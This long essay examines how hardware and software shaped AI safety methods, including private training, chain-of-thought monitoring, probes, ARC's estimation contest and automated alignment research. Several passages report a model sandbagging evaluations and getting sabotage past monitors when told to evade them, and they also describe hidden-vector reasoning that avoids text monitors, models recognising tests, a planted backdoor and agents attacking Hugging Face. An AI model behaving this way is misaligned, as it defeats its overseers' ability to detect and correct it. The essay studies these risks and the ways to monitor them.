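Differentially private training shortens each example's gradient, so it needs a separate gradient for every example. Ordinary training needs only the average, and the main software libraries had optimised that calculation so heavily that users could not access the individual gradients. In 2018, one of PyTorch's creators said that providing them was impossible with the techniques the library then used. Researchers could process examples one at a time, but this wasted the GPU's ability to work in parallel. *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization* (Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath, 2020) cites one project in which adding privacy lengthened training from 12 minutes to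 14 hours.

Two features of newer software removed most of the delay. Vectorisation runs code written for one example on the whole batch at once. Just-in-time compilation translates the program into instructions for the particular chip and merges many small operations into fewer large ones. The table compares the time for one pass through the data with the time the fastest ordinary training takes. The first column of figures is for the best alternative private software, and the second is for the new approach.

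| Model | Slowdown with other private software | Slowdown with the new approach |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Fully connected network | 3.9 times | 1.1 times |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 15 times | 1.3 times |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 7.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Word-embedding network | 35 times | 2.1 times |
| LSTM | 113 times | 2.3 times |

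For the LSTM, the time per pass fell from 407 seconds to 8.2. The training algorithm was the same, so software had caused nearly all of the earlier slowdown. The other software's hardware efficiency factor, $\eta$, was about 0.02 relative to the new approach. Google soon added the improvements to its library for private training, and another team used them to train BERT-Large, a much bigger language model.

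Faster software performs the same training in less time. This doesn't itself make a private model more accurate, but it makes larger experiments practical, and private training gains a lot from scale. The noise in the formula above doesn't grow with the batch size $B$, so dividing by a larger $B$ reduces it. With 4,096 examples in a batch instead of 128, the noise in the average is 32 times smaller. Larger batches also use each record more often, so developers have to add more noise or train for fewer steps, which cancels part of this gain.

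*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De et al., 2022) combined large batches with a bigger network and several altered copies of each image. These changes raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy without extra training data from 71.7% to 81.4% at the same level of privacy ($\varepsilon = 8$). Training without privacy protection reaches more than 95%, so the improvement closed less than half of the gap.

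Google released *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters that was trained privately from the start. Its developers planned the training run using scaling laws by McKenna and colleagues, which predict a private model's loss from its size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. VaultGemma was the largest privately trained language model with downloadable weights at the time. Its developers acknowledge that it is less useful than models trained without privacy, but argue that the gap can be narrowed systematically.

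*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap is. It measured the percentage of factually correct claims in a model's answers on three sets of topics.

| Set of topics | Gemma 3 1B, not private | VaultGemma 1B, private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
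| Pretraining | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma generally performs better than GPT-2, from 2019, but worse than Gemma 3, a recent model of the same size. On science, it does no better than GPT-2. The comparison with Gemma 3 is imperfect because VaultGemma's training data came from the older Gemma 2 series, so private training may not account for the whole difference.

Some of the loss is unavoidable because a strong privacy guarantee has to stop the model from reliably learning a fact that appears in only one record, whatever software or chip the developers use. More data and larger batches can help with facts that appear in many records, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap they would close.

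### How much each method recovered

| Method | Obstacle | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Linear programming could not use GPUs | Up to 1,000 times faster, with a new algorithm | Exponential worst case; no exact properties for most language tasks |
| Certified training with tight bounds | Higher cost than intervals | GPUs made the bounds affordable, but intervals still won | A loss that is hard to optimise |
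| Differentially private training | No cheap access to individual gradients | Slowdown fell from 4–113 times to 1–4 times | Lower accuracy because of the noise |

Private training is the clearest case of a software lottery, because its calculations stayed the same while their cost fell. It also fits the bitter lesson, because its accuracy improved once the software obstacle was removed and researchers could scale it up. Before 2020, someone who plotted its results against spending would have concluded that the method itself scaled badly, when the problem was largely the software.

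Verification supports the hardware explanation less directly. Its speedup was larger, but it came from both a new algorithm and GPUs, and nobody has measured their contributions separately. Certified training counts against the hardware explanation, because the GPU-friendly method prevailed mainly for another reason.

Verification, certified training and private training have not become dominant methods for language models. Verification can't yet handle models of this kind, certified training has mostly stayed with small image networks, and private training makes language models less accurate. Poor fit with the available hardware or software delayed verification and private training by several years, but in each case there was also a second problem. A funder who pays to remove a hardware or software obstacle will therefore probably learn how good a method is, but the method may still not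 catch up with the dominant one.

### Why successful ports are a biased sample

Three cases are very few, and researchers did not choose them at random. Adapting a method to new hardware or software (porting it) takes months of skilled work, so people port the methods they already believe in. Suppose 100 methods are neglected and 20 would recover if ported. Researchers port ten, and because they have some skill at picking promising ones, six recover. The observed recovery rate would be 60%, although the true rate among neglected methods is 20%. Unreported failures would push the observed rate up further.

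The sample is also biased in the other direction, because researchers can port a method only if they can afford to remove the obstacle. Private training needed only better software, and verification could use existing GPUs. A method that needs its own chip would cost tens of millions of dollars to test, so the methods that hardware has held back most are probably missing from the sample. The cases are evidence that software obstacles sometimes matter a great deal, but we can't use them to estimate how many good methods still lack a suitable chip.

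AI may reduce the first bias by making methods much easier to port. The runner-up in the 2026 verification competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points in the main track against the winner's 2,344. Both researchers also worked on nnenum, the verifier that runs only on CPUs, which came eleventh with 489. But they built Vibecheck mostly from techniques already known to work well on GPUs. Easier porting will correct the bias only if researchers also port methods they expect to fail.

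## Dominant methods when the model architecture changes

Researchers can test a leading method by changing the model's architecture, much as they can test a neglected method by removing an obstacle to its use. A method with general merit should carry over to a new architecture with modest changes. The results are mainly evidence about how much the method depends on the transformer, and only indirectly about the role of chips.

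### Why transformers write down their reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning probably depends on the transformer more than any other widely used safety method does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why. Within one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes a token and reads it back. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $m$ tokens before its answer, its longest chain of dependent steps covers $L(m+1)$ layers, compared with $L$ if it writes nothing first.

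Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing in a model that has only 100. The model would therefore have to pass intermediate results through text at least nine times, and a monitor could read them.

The text also has to be understandable. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their ordinary sense even when they aren't rewarded for it. On tasks that need less reasoning, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it could also omit the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

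Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called written reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, training on it could make it less honest, and a new architecture could remove the model's need to write it down. They asked developers to measure monitorability (how easily a monitor can catch a model's misconduct), publish the results, and consider them before adopting a new architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, the requested reporting becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

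The hardware lottery may have helped to create this opportunity, because readable reasoning is partly a by-product of a design that suits GPUs. Older designs such as the LSTM passed a hidden state from each token to the next, so they could carry a long computation forward without writing anything. Passing the state along also ruled out parallel training, which *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) lists among the reasons why transformers replaced them.

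### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models skip the text. Instead of writing a token, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer straight back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) defines the step as

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is the last layer's output, and $g$ either leaves that output unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of steps, the model writes its answer. One such model, COCONUT, learns this by gradually replacing stretches of written reasoning with vectors. Another, CODI, learns to compress its own written reasoning into them. The chain of dependent steps can be as long as before, but a monitor sees only numbers, which have no inherent meaning as text, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out.

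Models that reason in hidden vectors are hard to train, and for now both hardware and data favour written reasoning. According to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), the model has to produce the vectors one after another, so it loses some of the parallel processing that GPUs are good at, and training doesn't supervise the vectors directly. Astral Codex Ten says that transformers learn to reason largely by imitating human writing, and there is no comparable record of hidden vectors to imitate.

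Looped layers are a smaller step in the same direction. If a model with $L$ layers runs $k$ of them $r$ times, its effective depth is

$$L + k(r-1).$$

A four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times has an effective depth of eight. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that this looping is commercially appealing because a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, but need less memory and so cost less to run. Looping also increases the compute per token, so a model on a fixed compute budget can write fewer tokens, which limits how much looping is worthwhile.

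### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI used looped layers in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, did not deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example above, doubling the depth to 200 layers would reduce the minimum number of written steps from nine to four, so Astra would still have to write down its longest reasoning. Astral Codex Ten notes that a developer could get the same depth by stacking more ordinary layers, and that nobody had objected to this before.

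Critics worry more about future models, because if a little looping makes a model better and cheaper, developers have a reason to use more of it. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, also citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches.

Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. However, it was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

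Outside tests also found that Astra can do much more than other models without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models maths problems and did not let them write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only those that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Understanding AI cites another test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. If Fable had an even chance of solving a task, Astra would solve it about 90% of the time.

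Astra's greater capability is another possible cause, besides looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes add to this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. The ability to reason silently is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model that has it may still write its reasoning down. Even so, OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

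This further limits how far the bitter lesson supports reading a model's written reasoning, because giving the monitored model more compute makes it harder to monitor. The method could therefore become less useful even if developers kept the transformer unchanged.

OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but its staff have disagreed about how to do it. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers who had co-written the position paper and pressed for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. The researchers think their dismissals were related to this advocacy. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

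### Reading the hidden vectors instead

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety argument based on written reasoning works only if models "keep looking like LLMs". Developers might have to train them in ways that preserve readable reasoning, or train another model to translate whatever replaces it.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a translator of this kind that Anthropic has built for ordinary models. One network, $V$, turns an internal vector $h$ into a description in English, and another, $R$, rebuilds the vector from the description. The networks are trained to make the rebuilt vector $R(V(h))$ as close as possible to $h$. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, although it almost never mentioned this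 in its written reasoning. The method doesn't require the model to think in text, so it might still work if the architecture changes. But like sparse autoencoders, it optimises reconstruction, and a description can help to rebuild a vector even if some of its details are false.

Probes are a simpler option. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a COCONUT-style model with a planted backdoor. Probes on its hidden vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the model's answers looked fine. This is encouraging, but unlike a probe trained to detect a known problem, a person reading written reasoning can also notice a plan that nobody thought to look for.

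### Probes and steering on recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV are modern recurrent models that carry information forward in a hidden state but can still train in parallel. In simplified form, the state $s$ changes with each token according to

$$s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t.$$

Two steps of the form $s_t = a_ts_{t-1} + b_t$ combine into one step of the same form, because $s_2 = (a_2a_1)s_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$. A GPU can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in about 10 rounds. This simple update also limits how much serial reasoning a model can do in its state alone, so models that use it probably still need written reasoning for hard problems.

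*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* tests three transformer tools on RNNs. One, the tuned lens, uses linear probes to read a model's likely next token from its middle layers. As in transformers, the predictions were readable and became more accurate in later layers. Another tool uses probes to find knowledge that a model has but does not express. To test it, researchers fine-tuned models to give wrong answers under certain conditions. The probes recovered the right answers from the models' internal activity, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes.

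Steering needed more adaptation. In a transformer, researchers average the difference in internal activity between examples with and without a behaviour, then add the resulting vector to that activity while the model runs. The study introduced a version that changes the recurrent state instead. The state carries over to later tokens, so a single change can affect them too.

Methods that explain particular parts of a transformer are harder to apply to other architectures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that many techniques do not apply directly to Mamba and RWKV, which have no standard attention. Researchers would first have to learn how the recurrent state stores information and how to trace cause and effect through its updates. Some have started with behaviours already understood in transformers. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), for example,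 studies the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence, for which a circuit was already known in GPT-2.

Sparse autoencoders depend less on particular parts of the architecture, since training one requires only a vector $x$ from inside the model. Researchers could train one on a recurrent state, but they would have to check again whether its dictionary was useful, which is already doubtful for transformers. Success on Mamba and RWKV is also a fairly weak test of whether probes carry over to new architectures, because both models still process text in layers of vectors. It would be more surprising if probes worked on a design without such layers.

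### Preference training on diffusion models

Preference training has a different problem, because its usual formulas use the probability that the model assigns to an answer, which is hard to compute exactly for a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so developers can compute this probability in one pass by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills in the gaps over several rounds, in no fixed order. If it fills in ten tokens one at a time, there are about 3.6 million possible orders, and the exact probability depends on all of them.

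Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it calculates

$$s = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

and minimises $-\log \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) adapts the method to a diffusion model by replacing each of the four log-probabilities with an estimate of a lower bound. To make the estimate, the program masks random parts of the answer and measures how well the model fills them in.

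Random errors in these estimates raise the average loss even when the errors average to zero. For example, if the true value of $s$ is 0, the loss is 0.69, but if the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the average loss is 1.13. The researchers proved that the variance of the estimated $s$ sets an upper limit on both the bias and the noise in training, so they looked for ways to reduce that variance.

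*A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes two of the methods used to reduce the variance of the estimates. The first spreads the samples over many levels of masking instead of drawing several at the same level. The second uses the same masks for the model and its frozen copy, so that their errors partly cancel. If each estimate has a variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a variance of 0.2, compared with 2 if the errors were uncorrelated. The resulting model improved consistently on benchmarks for mathematics, code and alignment.

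*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, instead of on pairs. Each example needs half as many passes through the networks as in DPO, mostly because it contains one answer instead of two, so the compute per answer is about the same. The method does use less memory and cheaper data.

Preference training therefore moved to a very different kind of language model without a new theory of alignment. Researchers could keep the preference data and the basic objective, but they needed a better way to estimate probabilities. These estimates take more computation. Using eight random masks per answer, for instance, takes eight passes where an ordinary model needs one. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't require these estimates because it uses only finished answers.

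### How much each method depends on the transformer

This rough ranking runs from the most dependent method to the least.

| Method | What it needs | Effect of a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Hard reasoning has to pass through text | Looping weakens it; hidden-vector reasoning could remove its basis |
| Circuit analysis | Knowledge of the network's parts | Researchers have to study the new parts |
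| Steering | A place where adding a vector changes behaviour | Researchers adapted it to recurrent states |
| Preference training | Probabilities of answers, or good estimates | It worked on diffusion models with new estimates |
| Probes | Internal activity that contains the property | They worked on Mamba and RWKV |
| Red teaming through prompts | Inputs and outputs | Little or none |

The order of the upper rows could change, because different architectures weaken different methods. Mamba removes the attention heads that many circuit explanations rely on, but probably leaves the need for written reasoning. Looped layers keep the attention heads but probably remove that need. The ranking also doesn't measure how well each method works. Red teaming through prompts carries over easily to new architectures, but it can still miss failures that testers don't think to provoke.

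Preference training and probes pass the test well enough to suggest that their usefulness doesn't depend only on how well they fit the transformer. This doesn't prove the bitter lesson, since a method can work on many architectures without improving much as compute grows. Reading written reasoning does much worse on the test, but that is no reason to stop using it while models still write their reasoning down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, much of what investigators learned came from the agents' written reasoning, according to Understanding AI. A funder can reasonably pay for better monitors now and for probes or translators in case models stop writing their reasoning down. Developers also choose their architectures, so they can consider whether a change would lose them a useful monitor before they make it.

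## Trying neglected methods on an equal budget

For most neglected safety methods, nobody has removed an obstacle or tried the method on a new architecture. An equal-budget trial tests more directly whether a method deserves more money, by giving it the same compute, tuning effort and engineering time as the leading method. Such trials take a lot of skilled labour, but AI can now supply much of it.

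### Designing a fair trial

Compute is the easiest of the three to equalise. Tuning effort is harder, because researchers have had years to learn which settings work well for a popular method. They can count every setting they try for each method and report the best result after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the popular method stopped improving after ten attempts and the neglected one is still improving after a hundred, the trial ended too early to judge the neglected method.

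The comparison should plot results at several budgets against both useful FLOPs and money. Investing in better software might be worthwhile for a method that does better per useful FLOP but worse per dollar, but probably not for one that does worse on both.

The researchers should set the target and decide what would count as promising before they start, as Canale did. A suitable rule might be that the rival has at most twice as many failures as the leader at the largest of three budgets, and that the gap narrows with each increase in budget. Requiring the rival to beat the leader would be too strict for a method that few people have worked on. The exact threshold matters less than setting it in advance. A team that looks at 20 independent measures afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false success, has a 64% chance of finding at least one.

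One program is also a poor test of an idea, because the programmer makes many choices that the idea leaves open. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured the effect of these choices by having AI agents implement the same ideas repeatedly, in 3,048 attempts across 31 tasks. The ideas were ways to improve a classifier for tabular data and were unrelated to safety. In the largest set of experiments, programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point of accuracy.

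Ning and colleagues then compared the program that had scored best in development with fresh implementations of the same idea. The chosen program scored 0.38 points higher on average in one setup and 0.45 in another, so the best program's score tends to overstate how good its idea is. A few tasks produced most of this difference, and on a typical task it was close to zero. In their main tests, they also found no clear benefit from judging ideas by several programs instead of one. The bias was therefore real but small in this study, and nobody has measured it for safety methods.

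If researchers write $J$ programs for an idea and train each one $K$ times with different random seeds, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between programs and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between training runs. Extra runs of the same program reduce only the second term. In these experiments, a second run was worth paying for only if writing a program cost at least 9.5 to 13 times as much as training it. Training a large model usually costs far more than writing the code, so a trial of a safety method should normally spend its money on more implementations before it repeats any of them.

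### Explanations against random sampling

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges its theoretical work by comparing it with the usual method at equal compute. ARC wants to use a model's weights to calculate how often it will misbehave. The usual method is to run the model on many random inputs and count the failures, which works badly when failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in a million inputs, a thousand runs will almost certainly miss it.

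Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the criterion. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of a model $M$ gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2 \operatorname{Var}(M)$. ARC's estimate $G$ may take about as much time as those runs, and has to satisfy

$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \leq \varepsilon^2 \operatorname{Var}(M).$$

The estimate must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it has to follow from the network's structure, without ever assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. To help, the estimator receives an explanation of the network that is at most about as long as the network. Because an explanation could otherwise just contain the answer, the final version of the criterion averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

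ARC gives a simple case in which knowing a problem's structure helps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing all three together by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply the estimates, which takes about three million runs.

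Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reported the first full results in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple networks with random weights, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. Their method describes each layer's activity by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes these statistics until it reaches the output. For networks of fixed depth and width $n$, they proved that the best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling once the required error is small enough.

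In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with the same FLOPs when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The most encouraging result for safety was on rare events. Using about as many FLOPs as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that many runs could detect, with a relative error below 30%.

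The method has an advantage in FLOPs but, with the existing code, not yet in running time. Wu and colleagues report that operations that make up a small share of the FLOPs take most of the time, and their count excludes some redundant work that better kernels could avoid. They expect more programming to solve this, which is plausible because nearly all the remaining work is matrix multiplication. Until someone does that programming, the method would compare less favorably in dollars than in FLOPs.

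### What an open contest added

ARC then invited others to improve on its method in a contest. Entrants could use any approach, including sampling, because ARC ultimately wants whatever performs best (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). Under the rules published by AIcrowd, ARC's partner, the contest was close to an ideal equal-budget trial. The organisers set a FLOP budget for each network and counted operations with their own software, so faster chips gave no advantage. They fixed the scoring formula in advance and planned to decide the prizes on networks that no entrant had seen.

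The formula multiplies an entry's squared error by the share of the budget it used, or by a minimum share if it used less. Sampling works well as a baseline under this formula because halving the number of samples doubles the expected squared error, which leaves the product unchanged. An entrant therefore gains only by finding a better method.

The contest had two main phases, which favoured opposite methods. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in Phase 1, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in Phase 2, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The budget in each phase was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

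Among the methods that Phase 1 entrants described publicly, sampling stayed ahead, provided entrants spread the inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that even an improved version of ARC's approach had about eight times the error of such sampling. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) found that in Phase 2, the sampling methods that had won Phase 1 scored about 200 times worse than a cumulant method.

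A conjecture by Wu and colleagues helps to explain the reversal. They expect the error of a method that tracks cumulants up to order $K$ to be at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Between the two phases, $L/n$ fell from 1/8 to 1/64. With $K = 3$, this lowers the limit on the error by a factor of 512, while the error of 65,000 random samples hardly changes. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, by another entrant, reports measurements that show the same pattern. The table gives the mechanistic method's error divided by that of ordinary sampling on a matching budget, so a value below 1 means the mechanistic method had the smaller error.

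| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

A trial at a single network shape would have given a clear result that was wrong for other shapes. The organisers' choice of shape decided the winner, and one of the organisers has a stake in mechanistic methods. However, the wider shape is closer to that of real language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128.

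Engineering effort mattered as much as shape. The most accurate algorithm that 504aldo started from would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. An entry that exceeds the budget counts as a prediction of zero, so a trial that tested only the published algorithm would have recorded a complete failure. Over a series of versions, 504aldo got the same basic idea to run on a quarter of the budget, with Claude writing all the code.

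Entrants also found quick ways to learn when to stop refining a method. According to jamesrahenry, one test replaced a single internal quantity of a working estimator with its true value, to show the most that improving that quantity could achieve. In Phase 1, even perfect averages and covariances at every layer would have reached only about fifth place, so there was little point in refining methods that track only those. Each test took about 15 minutes on a GPU. Safety researchers could do the same with a two-stage monitor by replacing the first stage's output with answers that people have checked. If the monitor still misses most misconduct, improving the first stage alone won't fix the problem.

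*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* spent most of its effort on a mechanistic method because a misread table made the method seem to beat the sampling baseline.

A losing method can also be useful when combined with the winner. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes an entry that took three-quarters of its estimate from a mechanistic method and a quarter from sampling. The two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated, and the blend reduced the squared error by 25%. With uncorrelated errors, these weights give a 25% reduction even when the weaker method has three times the squared error of the stronger one. A trial of safety methods should therefore record which failures each method catches as well as how many, because a neglected monitor that catches fewer attacks than the leader may still be worth running if it catches different ones.

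All these results are for untrained networks with random weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because their method is reliable only for random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan for trained models. ARC would watch a network during training, record each structure as it forms, use the record to improve the estimate of catastrophic behaviour, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

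According to the post, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of recording structure and using it in this way. ARC has also done little concrete work on realistic inputs or on defining what the model should be aligned to. The author writes that good toy examples would be a big success and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC's approach is a good example of how to test a neglected method, and it shows that a method can pass its first fair test and still be far from usable.

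### Proofs as a use for compute

A shortage of people who could write proofs held back formal verification. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the proof that a small operating-system kernel meets its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Hardly anyone could put that much work into verifying ordinary software, let alone an AI system.

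AI now supplies much of this labour. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

Formal methods can benefit from GPUs even though a proof checker gains little from them. A language model generates many attempted proofs on GPUs, and the checker discards the wrong ones. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a correct proof, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gains will be smaller, but the method still combines search and learning, as Sutton recommends.

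A proof checker without bugs also avoids the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. It has no errors to exploit, so a proof that passes on the five-thousandth attempt is as valid as one that passes on the first.

The weak point is the specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also has to require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. This mistake is obvious, but one in a specification hundreds of pages long might not be, and a more thorough search for proofs is more likely to find the loophole.

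Safety is much harder to specify than sorting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three things a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions will meet the specification in that model. AI can increasingly produce such proofs, but they cover only what the world model includes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach.

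The approach has the best chance where people can already write down what they want. Engineers can specify that the voltages in a power grid must stay within certain limits, but nobody can write a formula for not manipulating a user. AI can draft specifications too, but a person has to judge whether they capture the intention, because a proof checker can't. One partial test is to write deliberately bad programs and see whether the specification rejects them.

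A fair trial of formal methods would start with software, including code written by AI systems. One team could spend its budget on proofs and another could spend the same amount on conventional tests and review. Outside attackers could then look for faults in both programs. If proofs do better only when the cost of writing the specification is left out, the method is still limited by a shortage of human labour, but in writing specifications rather than proofs.

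### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also run whole trials. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and shared their results on a forum. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

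The study has many features of a fair trial. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on several benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark was hidden from them entirely. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

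Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on the task and together submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Through noise alone, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value, compared with about one for the best of four, the average number of human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while each researcher received $150.

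The check on lost capability was also weak. For five of the ten failures, the winning method lowered scores on a test of following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed because the check had too few questions to reliably detect a drop of that size.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than 28 people could have tested, but the search was still narrow because most were variations on a few themes. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the existing literature, which the agents read before they began. Automated researchers like these can therefore help popular methods stay popular in the next round of research.

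The half-hour limit and the need for a benchmark exclude other methods. An agent could not have trained a large weight-sparse model, run debates with human judges, or worked out how to explain a trained network. If funders relied on automated trials, methods that are quick to score would gain better settings and more evidence, and would look even stronger compared with methods nobody had tried.

Asking for new ideas helps to some extent. In two extra runs, the agents could test only methods that another model rated sufficiently novel, and their benchmark results were as good as before or better. In a separate test that simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Starting from a human idea, by contrast, made no clear difference to the final scores.

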